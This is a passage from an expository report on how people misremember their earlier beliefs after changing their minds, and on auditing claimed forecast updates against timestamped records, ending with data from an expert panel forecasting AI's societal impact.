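In most of the studies described so far, people learned how something turned out and then tried to recall their forecast of it. An open question, such as whether a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040, has no outcome to distort the memory, only the person's present opinion. Social psychologists have tested whether present opinion is enough by changing people's opinions with arguments, without revealing any outcome, and then asking what those opinions used to be. These experiments are closer to reporting an update on an open question than the classic hindsight experiments are. If memory follows present opinion, two forecasters who moved in opposite directions will also misremember in opposite directions, whereas learning an outcome shifts everyone's memory the same way.

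### School bussing and the assumption of stability

In the best-known experiment, published in 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, according to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students returned to discuss bussing in small groups with others who shared their view, but one member of each group was working for the experimenters and argued strongly for the opposite side. According to the summary in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), students tended to move towards the arguments they heard, and then recalled their original opinions as closer to their new ones than to the ones they had first given.

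The participants had not learned a right answer about bussing, so their error is consistency bias and not hindsight bias in the strict sense. Researchers have found similar errors when people recall their past political opinions or how satisfied they were with a dating partner.

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now and applying an assumption about whether opinions of that kind tend to stay the same or change. He suggested that the students in the bussing experiment had assumed their opinions were stable. That assumption is reasonable for most opinions most of the time, but it fails when an opinion has changed, which is when people have an update to report.

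The theory also explains how people could overstate an update. If two forecasters recorded 50% and are at 60% six months later, one who assumes their view was stable might recall having been at 55% and understate the change. Another who assumes that six months of news must have changed their mind might recall 30% and overstate it.

There is some evidence for the second kind of error. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, cite several studies in which people exaggerated how much their personality had improved over time, including Conway and Ross's *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. Graham and Coppock also cite a 2012 review by Briñol and Petty, which concludes that people can miss real changes in their attitudes and see changes that never happened.

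The studies of exaggerated change concern flattering changes in people's own characters, so they suggest only by analogy that people overstate their belief updates. The analogy seems strongest for people who are proud of changing their minds, since they would see a large update as an improvement. Ross's theory can also explain an error in either direction after the fact. Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014) note in a student research report, *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, that it is unclear why people assume stability in some cases and change in others. A proper test would measure this assumption before asking people to recall their earlier beliefs.

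### Reading one side of the evidence

Wolfe and Williams ran two experiments in which a summary of research changed people's minds, which makes them especially relevant to reported updates. The question was whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They chose this question because students disagree about it but rarely know the research, and because hardly any students have children, so their views were unlikely to be firm.

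At the start of the semester, students at an American university took a long online survey in which they rated their belief from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"). The researchers invited only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. In the first experiment, 128 students came to the laboratory seven to eleven weeks later. Each read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side from the scientific literature. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so about half the students read one that opposed their view and the rest read one that supported it.

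After some comprehension tests, the students rated their belief again. The experimenter took that sheet away and handed them another, which asked them to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester.

The second experiment repeated this with 117 other students after six to ten weeks. They read the text on paper and could take notes, as if studying for an exam.

The three ratings columns in the table below show published averages from Wolfe and Williams. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for students who believed in spanking, so a low number always means a strong opinion and a higher number means movement towards the other side. The last two columns are differences between these averages and do not appear in the paper. The actual change is the second rating minus the first, and the implied change is the second rating minus the recalled one.

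| Experiment and text | First rating | Second rating | Recalled first rating | Actual change | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opposing | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 1, agreeing | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 2, opposing | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| 2, agreeing | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

In both experiments, students who read an opposing text recalled an initial opinion that implied they had changed only about a quarter as much as they really had. On average, these students had not switched sides, since their rating after reading, 4.02, was below the midpoint of 5. Their opinion had gone from strong to weak, but they remembered it as having been fairly weak before they read the text.

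Belief ratings are not probabilities, so forecasters may not misremember in the same proportion. If they did, someone who went from 20% to 60% would recall starting at 50% and report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, when the actual ratio was 6.

### How much of the change was drift

The opposing text caused only part of the 1.79-point change. Because the researchers picked students with strong opinions, some had probably marked a more extreme number than they would have on another day, and their second rating would have been more moderate whatever they read. Opinions can also drift over two months. Even students who read a text supporting their view became slightly more moderate, by 0.42 points in the first experiment. Their average recollection of their original opinion exactly matched their new average opinion, so it did not reflect this change.

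Because participants were randomly assigned, the drift should have affected both groups about equally, so comparing the groups should remove it. In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved 1.37 points further than the others (1.79 − 0.42), and their recollections were off by 0.93 points more. Their remembered starting points therefore revealed only about a third of the extra change. In the second experiment, the share was 38%. The result holds after this correction, but the better estimate is that people's memories would reveal about a third of a change caused by evidence, rather than a quarter.

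The paper also gives the same F value, 77.57, for the change in opinion and the error in memory among students who read the opposing text in the first experiment. This is probably a copying mistake. Judging from the averages, the F value for the memory error should be nearer 50, which is still far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

Wolfe and Williams also report that students who changed their ratings more misremembered their first ratings more. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between texts, because the change and the memory error are both measured from the same first rating, which partly guarantees that they rise together. For example, a student who would usually answer 3 but carelessly marked 1 will later seem to have both changed and misremembered by two points.

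Understanding the text did not seem to help students recall what they used to think. Recall was no better among those who recognised more of its sentences, answered more questions about it or listed more of its evidence. If this holds more widely, a person can summarise evidence very well and still be wrong about how much it changed their mind. But the first experiment's questions were too hard to distinguish good readers from poor ones reliably, and the samples may have been too small to detect a modest relationship.

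The students may not have had much to remember. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some of them made up an opinion to answer the survey. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, cautions that the results would probably differ for deeply held beliefs. He describes the students' beliefs as mostly moderate. The researchers selected for ratings near the ends of the scale, but a person can mark a 2 without caring much about the subject. An analyst who has defended a forecast in print has better memories to draw on than these students did, but someone who says "I used to be sceptical" about a topic they had barely considered is more like the students.

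### Recalling the old opinion first

In both experiments, students stated their present opinion just before recalling their old one. They may have anchored on the number they had just written, or wanted to look consistent with it. Hessler and colleagues tested this with a new topic, whether violence on television causes real violence. They gave every student a text opposing that student's view. One group then rated their present belief before recalling their old one, while another group recalled their old belief first.

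Recalling their earlier opinion before stating their present one did not make people significantly more accurate. The first group changed by 2.51 points and misremembered their starting point by 1.47, while the second changed by 2.73 and misremembered by 1.98. Their recollections therefore imply changes of 1.04 and 0.75 points, or 41% and 27% of the actual ones. Wolfe and Williams mention that order also made no difference in their follow-up. So people seem to use their present opinion to work out their earlier one even when nobody has asked them to state it.

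Hessler and colleagues also found that students' present beliefs predicted their recollections, while their original ratings did not. But within each side, every student had started at one of only three points on the scale, so the original ratings varied too little to predict much. The result therefore doesn't show that students had lost all memory of their original ratings.

The students also rated topics they had read nothing about, such as the effect of social media on relationships. Those ratings changed by about 1 point between the sessions, and the memory errors averaged 0.7 to 0.9. These figures probably count the size of each change and ignore its direction, although the report does not say so. If so, they show that individual opinions change without new evidence, even when the group average stays the same.

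Some evidence links noticing a change of mind with wanting to learn more. Students who misremembered less in this experiment were more interested in reading other articles on television violence (r = −0.26), while the size of the change did not predict their interest. Denison (2019), in *Awareness of Belief Change About Gun Control Predicts Information Seeking*, found that students who recalled their old belief more accurately were more likely to read extra articles about gun control, but not about other topics. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people who think their beliefs never change may see little point in reading the other side. But some students may have cared more about the subject, which would probably make them both remember their views better and want to read more.

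### Asking "Did this change your view?"

A listener could ask people directly whether the evidence changed their view, instead of asking what they used to think. Lord, Ross and Lepper did this in a 1979 study in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and reported that their attitudes had become more extreme. This result became the standard evidence for attitude polarisation, the idea that mixed evidence pushes opponents' views further apart.

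Later researchers compared these self-ratings with measurements taken before and after reading. Miller and colleagues did so in 1993, Munro and Ditto in 1997 using scientific information relevant to a stereotype, and Corner and colleagues in 2012 on climate change. According to Wolfe and Williams, the two did not consistently agree. Researchers have most often found polarisation by asking people how much they had changed, and before-and-after measurements mostly do not support that finding.

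Wolfe and Williams suggest that some findings of polarisation may reflect poor awareness of one's own attitude change. But the error in their own experiments doesn't explain those findings, because their students remembered less change than had occurred, whereas people in the polarisation studies reported more.

Graham and Coppock offer a better explanation, which they call response substitution. When people are asked how their opinion changed, they often answer with their current opinion instead. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, had made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent said more likely. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway.

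To check such answers, researchers ran experiments with information that people were unlikely to have seen already. In one, participants read a profile of Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota, and rated how likely they would be to support him on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen half read a version that included an accusation of sexual harassment. The accusation lowered support among Republicans by about 2 points and made no detectable difference among Democrats.

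Another group read the accusation and answered the direct question. Among Democrats, 87% said it made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it had no effect. Taken at face value, these answers put the loss of support in the wrong party. Some Democrats may have been sincere, since people already near the bottom of the support scale can't show much of a further drop. But this can't explain why most Republicans reported no effect.

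Graham and Coppock repeated the comparison for ten pieces of information and both parties. Answers to the direct question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 cases, a count that the paper's errata leave unchanged. Coin flips would do at least this badly about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that the answers are worse than guessing, though a useful question should do better than chance. Many of the true effects were also close to zero, and the sign of a tiny effect is partly luck.

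The evidence for substitution is stronger. When people could first say how much they supported a candidate or policy, the share who said the information had changed their view fell by 10 percentage points. Among Republicans given a summary of the 2017 tax cuts and asked only how it had changed their support, 70% said it made them more supportive and none said less. In another group of Republicans, who rated their support first, 30% said more and 11% said less. The experiment found that the summary had only small, statistically insignificant effects in both parties. The Republican groups had 37 and 47 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

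This evidence comes from questions on which people had a party to support. Independents, who had less party loyalty to express, changed their answers by only about 2 points when they could state their opinion first, though the margin of error was wide. A forecaster discussing fusion may take the question more literally. But "that result moved me a lot" can also mean "I now believe this strongly", in which case a listener learns nothing from it about the likelihood ratio.

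Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present opinion and then for the opinion they would hold if they had never learned the information. This method gave the wrong sign in only 3 of the 20 cases, though the comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy because the method shares some of its data with the experiment. It also underestimated some effects and overestimated others. Republicans' answers implied that the accusation had lowered their support for Cornish by about 1 point, half the drop measured in the experiment, while Democrats' answers implied a drop of half a point where the experiment showed none.

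### Reminding people what they used to think

If people can't remember their old opinion, researchers could tell them what it was, but the reminder may alter what they say next. Hessler and colleagues had a third group of students confirm their original rating with an experimenter before giving their present one. The experimenter said this was to check that the data had been matched correctly. These students reported a change of 1.72 points, about a third less than those who had no reminder.

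Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*, report the same effect in an experiment on television violence. The two reports may share some data, because their designs are so similar. Wolfe, Williams and colleagues argue that people form an opinion from whatever comes to mind most easily, and that a reminder brings the old opinion to mind. Hessler and colleagues had suggested that students wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenter, which could produce the same result.

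Wixon and Laird (1976), in *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm*, discuss two experiments in which researchers got people to act against their own attitudes. Reminding people of their original attitudes prevented attitude change in one experiment but not in the other, a difference Wixon and Laird attribute to when the reminder came. It is therefore safest to ask for a forecaster's present probability before looking up the recorded one, because a forecaster who has just seen an old figure of 20% may say 50% when they would otherwise have said 60%.

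In their second experiment, on gun control, Wolfe and colleagues asked one group to confirm a belief opposite to the one they had originally reported. Four out of five accepted it as their own. Hart (2021), in *MisInformation about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs*, gives the delay since the original survey as one to three months. Some students may have noticed the mistake and gone along with it to be polite, or agreed without reading carefully.

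The false reminder did not affect what students said they believed now. This is a problem for the theory that people build opinions from whatever comes to mind, since the false belief should have come to mind as easily as a true one. The effect of true reminders may also be modest. *Does Misinformation About Past Beliefs Influence Current Beliefs?* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on this experiment, found no overall difference between the groups. By 2022 the sample had reached 324 people, and the researchers concluded in a poster, *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs* (Hart, Russell and colleagues, 2022), that reminders do pull present beliefs back towards old ones.

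## How to test a claimed update against a timestamped forecast

A timestamped forecast is a probability for a stated question, stored with a date that nobody can alter afterwards. With such a forecast, a listener can check a claimed update without relying on the speaker's memory. The check has five steps:

1. Find a forecast that the person recorded shortly before the evidence arrived, on the same question and with the same deadline.
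2. Ask for the person's present probability. Do this before mentioning the old figure, because a reminder can pull the answer back towards it.
3. Ask what probability the person held just before the evidence arrived, again without showing them the record.
4. Convert the three probabilities to odds. The present odds divided by the recorded odds give the actual likelihood ratio, and the present odds divided by the recalled odds give the reported one.
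5. Find people who made forecasts at both times but did not see the evidence, and work out by what factor their odds changed. Divide the actual likelihood ratio by this factor to remove the effect of other news.

It is important to ask for numbers, because a vague answer can't be compared with a recorded forecast. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes the answers of scholars who had designed studies with researchers they disagreed with. When asked whether they or their adversary had shifted their beliefs, about 34% reported an update, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

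The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows why the fifth step matters. In 2023, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may not explain all of the drop. Six people in that group lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those explanations are also self-reports, so a similar group that followed the news but skipped the debate would have been better evidence.

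### Two invented cases

Suppose a transport ministry asks its staff every month for the probability that a new bridge will open by the end of next year. In May, parliament approves extra money for the bridge. A few days later, the ministry sends a randomly chosen half of the staff an inspection report on the foundations, then asks everyone for a new forecast. Among those who did not get the report, the typical forecast rises from 40% to 50%, so the money multiplied their odds by 1.5.

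Two people who read the report give these answers:

| | Engineer | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prior | 10% | 40% |
| Recalled prior | 25% | 20% |
| Present probability | 40% | 60% |
| Reported likelihood ratio | 2 | 6 |
| Actual likelihood ratio | 6 | 2.25 |
| Actual ratio without the effect of the money | 4 | 1.5 |

The engineer says that the report mostly confirmed what they already thought. This understates the change, because the report seems to have multiplied their odds by 4, not by the 2 that their account implies. The accountant claims to have been a sceptic until the report came out. That account implies that the report multiplied their odds by 6, which overstates the change because the record supports a factor of only 1.5.

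The ministry can be surer that the accountant misremembered than that the engineer did. The factor of 1.5 is only typical, and the engineer may have cared more about the money than most people did. If the money alone tripled the engineer's odds, they really were at 25% when the report arrived. But the accountant's memory is right only if the extra money halved their forecast.

Choosing the readers at random also matters. If staff had decided for themselves whether to read the report, those who skipped it might have been following the bridge less closely, and so would have reacted less to the money as well.

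### What a series of forecasts adds

If the engineer had made a forecast every day, the ministry could look up the one from the day before the report. A series of forecasts also lets us check whether someone's revisions are about the right size, because a rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold in future, weighted by how likely each one is.

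Suppose a forecaster gives a bridge a 30% chance of opening on time. Next week it will undergo a load test, which the forecaster thinks it has a 40% chance of passing. If it passes, the forecaster will go up to 60%, and if it fails, down to 10%. The probability-weighted average of the two revised forecasts is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, which matches the current forecast, as it should. If the average were 40%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 40% today. So a forecaster who expects the next revision to be upwards on average has not fully updated on the evidence they already have.

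A forecaster can reasonably know which direction a forecast is more likely to move. A candidate may be sure to win unless they blunder, with a 10% chance of a blunder in each of the two remaining weeks. Their chance of winning is 81%. Next week it will probably rise to 90%, but it has a 10% chance of dropping to zero, so the average is still 81%.

A run of upward revisions on one question may only mean that the news was good. But if someone's upward revisions are usually followed by more upward revisions, across many unrelated questions, they are probably underreacting to news. Their actual update just after a piece of evidence will then be smaller than the evidence justified, even if they report it accurately.

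### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what the evidence was. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

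The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). Since q equals p on average, this difference averages zero.

Here is the calculation for a forecaster who goes from 50% to 30%, then to 60%, then to 90%:

| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 |
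| 60% to 90% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.06, but this doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted. If the event happens, the forecast goes to 100%, total movement becomes 0.23 and the total reduction in uncertainty becomes 0.25, so movement is now slightly too low. If the event doesn't happen, the totals become 1.03 and 0.25.

A perfectly rational forecaster's movement can differ from the initial uncertainty every time. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone estimating the chance that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16 either way. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, but no single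 path has that value.

A single forecast path is strong evidence of irrational updating only if it is very erratic. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07 by the time the question resolves. Reaching that would take about 23 swings between 35% and 65%. Too little movement on one question proves nothing, because some rational forecasts rise to 100% in tiny steps. The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual statistics, which would take about 14 paths like the one in the table.

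They applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. Random errors in entering beliefs could produce this, but the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief of 50%, which they consider implausible. People whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second. The correlation was 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average, but only 0.23 in the whole group.

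A listener who knows that a forecaster habitually changes their forecasts too much should discount even an accurately reported update. But the test can miss mistakes. Forecasters who always jump from 50% to 75% will pass it, because the term 2p − 1 is zero at 50%. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence can pass too. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, which may be common. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

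### How accurate forecasters revise

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 people in the Good Judgment Project revised their forecasts on 481 questions. They measured each person's revision habits on half of that person's questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. The best forecasters made frequent, small revisions. The average revision was 20 percentage points, and the average person made two forecasts per question, counting the first. Superforecasters, the top 2% each season, later worked in teams and averaged revisions of 11 points and five forecasts per question.

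Small revisions and frequent revisions seem to go with accuracy for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than anyone else, but their last forecasts were much better.

Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would therefore be a mistake, as would treating a large claimed update as a sign of poor judgement. When Atanasov and colleagues simulated shrinking all revisions by up to 30%, the error of people's last forecasts grew by up to 4%. Increasing revisions by 20% to 30% reduced the error by only 0.3%, which suggests a small underreaction.

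This seems to contradict the 20% excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same tournament. But the simulation scored only the last forecast, which depends on the net change from the first, while the movement test counts every revision in either direction. Forecasters can move back and forth too much and still end up too close to where they began. Atanasov and colleagues also ran a version of the movement test, and only the people who made small revisions passed it.

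There is some evidence that people can learn to revise better. The project randomly chose about half of its forecasters to receive an hour of training on topics such as base rates and combining sources. The trained forecasters were 8% to 10% more accurate, and their revisions were 12% smaller, although the training included no instruction to make small ones. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from 9% to 55%.

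These habits may not suit every subject. News about geopolitics often arrives gradually, but a drug trial produces a few very informative results, so a good forecaster of drug trials may have to change a forecast by a large amount at once.

### Ways a record can mislead

When the question changes, a new probability can look like an update. Someone who gave fusion power a 20% chance by 2040 and now gives it 60% by 2050 may not have updated at all. Vague forecasts are even harder to test. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A forecaster who wrote those words can later claim almost any prior.

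The passage of time can change what a forecast should be, even if the question's wording stays the same. Suppose a forecaster says in January that a volcano has a 50% chance of erupting by the end of the year, and thinks the risk is the same every month. If it hasn't erupted by July, the forecast should have dropped to about 29%. A forecaster who sees worrying new measurements and still says 50% has multiplied the odds by about 2.4, although the two recorded numbers are identical. Forecasts from a comparison group that hadn't seen the measurements would reveal this update.

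Forecasts can also become out of date. The typical question in the study by Atanasov and colleagues stayed open for 81 days, and most people rarely revised their forecasts. The scoring system carried each forecast forward until its owner changed it, so a figure of 20% for 1 June might date from April. An auditor should use the date the person last entered the number. About a fifth of the average forecaster's entries repeated the previous number, and these are useful because they show the person still stood by that forecast.

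Rounding distorts likelihood ratios most near 0% and 100%. A recorded 1% could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the likelihood ratio is uncertain by a factor of 3. A recorded 0% is worse, because no finite likelihood ratio can raise it. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues regret using a scale in 1988 and 1997 that offered no options between 0% and 10%. Rounding matters less for the movement test. In one simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, rounding to the nearest 5% changed the result by 0.1%, and rounding to the nearest 10% changed it by about 9%, although the effect varied between simulations.

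Regression to the mean can look like a belief update. If an auditor picks the people with the most extreme recorded forecasts, their later forecasts will tend to be more moderate whatever evidence they see, as probably happened with the students who read about spanking. The comparison group should therefore consist of people whose recorded forecasts were just as extreme.

Choosing forecasts by what happened afterwards is also misleading. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with a supermarket that predicts sales of thousands of items. If we look only at the items that sold nothing, every prediction was too high, even if the predictions were as good as they could be, because nobody can predict negative sales.

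The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 surprising events a 10% chance, and five of them happen. An auditor who studies only those five will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated them and had to make five large updates, even though the 50 forecasts together were perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping forecasts by the value predicted rather than by the outcome.

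A group's median forecast can also change because people join or leave. If five panel members say 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, their median is 30%. If the two lowest then leave, the median rises to 60% although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only people who took part in both rounds avoids this problem, but those who stay may differ from those who left.

Forecasters may also have reasons to record forecasts they don't believe. Tichy describes a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis. If the economy does well, nobody remembers the prediction, but if the crisis comes, the doomsayer gets television interviews and book sales. The doomsayer may later report a small update from a prior they never held.

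Scoring every forecast with a proper scoring rule reduces this incentive, because people then get the best expected score by stating their real probability. The Good Judgment Project used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.42 if they say 30%, and 0.50 if they say 10% or 50%. But the project also gave the top 2% superforecaster status, and someone who cares only about reaching the top may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts.

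Selective publication is harder to detect, because every published forecast may be genuine. Someone can write down ten predictions privately and publish only the one that came true. Readers can't learn about the other nine from the date on that prediction. The best protection is a public list of questions, agreed in advance, with a forecast for each.

A cryptographic hash can help show that a forecast wasn't backdated. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and with a sound function it is practically impossible to find a different text that produces the same string. A forecaster can write down a forecast, add a long random password, and publish only the hash of the combined text on a site whose dates they do not control. The password keeps readers from discovering the forecast early by hashing every percentage from 0 to 100. After the outcome, the forecaster publishes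 the text and the password, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the forecast is the original.

Hashing doesn't prevent a forecaster from revealing forecasts selectively. A forecaster could publish 101 hashes, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and later reveal only the forecast that looks best. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes the forecaster published, and should be suspicious of any whose forecasts remain unrevealed.

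### Designs that do not rely on memory

It is better to have people state in advance how far a particular result would move them than to ask them to recall a prior. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 22 participants, who looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI. In its example, a worried participant gives an existential catastrophe a 25% chance, and some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The participant's estimate will drop to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't.

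These numbers average to 25%, so they satisfy the rule about expected future beliefs. By giving them, the participant also commits to a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 if the event happens. If the event happens and the participant says in 2030 that it barely mattered, anyone can compare that remark with the ratio.

The rule also shows that some promises to update are inconsistent, even if they sound open-minded. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and an experiment a 50% chance of success can't consistently say that success would raise the claim's chance to 60%, because it could raise it to 40% at most.

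The Forecasting Research Institute's public *adversarial-collab* repository includes each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so outsiders cannot match a famous person's remark to a particular row. If the institute surveys the participants again, outsiders will be able to check whether the participants as a group move as far as they expected.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose a more public version, which they call reputational bets. Before running a study together, rival schools of thought would state how likely they consider each result and how much it would change their beliefs. For example, sceptics of long-range forecasting might give a 10% chance to a large advantage for experts, and their opponents might give it 50%. Finding such an advantage would have a likelihood ratio of 5 in the opponents' favour, which would raise a neutral observer's confidence in the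 opponents' view from 50% to 83%. Not finding one would lower it from 50% to 36%. Reviewers would keep scorecards and give failing grades to people who went back on their bets without offering a testable reason. It is not yet clear whether researchers would accept the grades.

Advance commitments have limits because people may mispredict their own reactions, and the result may arrive together with other news. The institute's participants answered one question at a time, so their answers do not show how they would respond if several of the events happened together. Someone who updates less than they promised may therefore have a good reason, but they should be able to say what it is.

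Forecasters can't commit in advance to how they will treat evidence they don't foresee, but they can write down a likelihood ratio as soon as it arrives. This also separates the evidence from other news. By then they already know the evidence, however, so hindsight bias may make it seem too predictable, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Comparing the ratio with the next forecast provides a partial check. If a forecaster at 20% writes down a ratio of 6 but then moves only to 40%, the move implies a ratio of 2.7, and they should explain the difference while they still remember their reasons.

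### Was the number ever a real belief?

Someone confronted with an old forecast can reply that they never really believed the number, and sometimes this is true. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues warn that people asked for a probability may instead judge something that feels more natural, such as how aggressive a government is, and then turn that impression into a number. Making a forecast can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. *Deliberation and confidence change* cites experimental evidence that people become more confident in a claim after endorsing it.

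Atanasov and colleagues assume that forecasts are a reasonable proxy for beliefs, partly because the Brier score rewards honesty. Their data give this some support. Forecasters' accuracy on one half of the questions correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other half, which would be very unlikely if they were entering arbitrary numbers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) also report that finer-grained scales improve accuracy, so even small differences between forecasts seem to carry information. But these results come from volunteers who chose their questions and knew they would be scored, so the results are weaker evidence about a number that someone made up during a conversation.

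An auditor can measure how much a person's forecast varies without relevant news by asking for it twice, a few days apart. If the answers are 20% and 30%, a recalled prior of 30% is no sign of hindsight bias, but a recalled prior of 60% needs an explanation beyond this variation.

Even a careless record of a forecast is usually a better guide to what someone believed than their later memory, because they made it before the new evidence could influence them. The best reason to set the record aside is conflicting evidence from the same time. For example, a forecaster who wrote down 20% but also bet a month's salary at even odds that the event would happen probably did not believe the 20%.

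## Recorded AI forecasts and claims to have updated on capability releases

No published study seems to have asked people who forecast AI to recall their earlier forecasts and then checked the answers. The closest is Tetlock's survey of experts on the Soviet Union, done more than thirty years ago. So nobody knows how badly AI forecasters misremember their priors, or even whether their errors are mostly toward what actually happened.

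Many dated forecasts about AI are available, and they show how far people's views actually moved. Recalled priors are harder to find, because they are recorded only when someone says publicly what they used to think.

### How an expert panel changed its forecasts in nine months

The most useful of these records is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Panellists write down their reasons, which may help them remember their forecasts later, as it did for participants in the 1988 experiment by Hell and colleagues.

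The first survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists gave each level a probability, from which the Institute calculated an expected level. It repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the comparison in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

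| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster rows cover the 264 people who answered both times. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one.

An average rise of 0.20 could mean that everyone went up by 0.2, or that 60% of people went up a whole level and 40% went down one. LEAP's panel was somewhere in between. Most people barely moved, but about 40 made a large upward revision and about 29 made a large downward one. If large revisions were equally likely in each direction, a split at least this uneven would happen nearly a quarter of the time. If each large revision was 1.5 levels, they raised the average by only 0.06, so most of the rise came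 from small revisions by everyone else. Some of the large revisions may also be noise.

These opposing revisions would make memory errors hard to see in an average. Suppose the panellists recalled changing their forecasts by only a third as much as they really did, as in the spanking experiments. Someone who went up by 1.5 levels would remember starting one level too high, and someone who went down by 1.5 would remember starting one level too low. These errors would mostly cancel, averaging 0.04 of a level across the panel. A researcher who compared only the average recalled and recorded forecasts would conclude that the panellists remembered their forecasts very accurately.

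What a forecaster says can also change a lot when their expected level barely moves. In mid-2025, the level that superforecasters most often rated most likely was "technology of the decade". By spring 2026, it was "technology of the century". Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to level 7, 35% to level 8 and 25% to level 9, and then swaps the first two numbers. They can truthfully say that they used to expect something like credit cards and now expect something like electricity, even though their expected level has risen by only 0.05.

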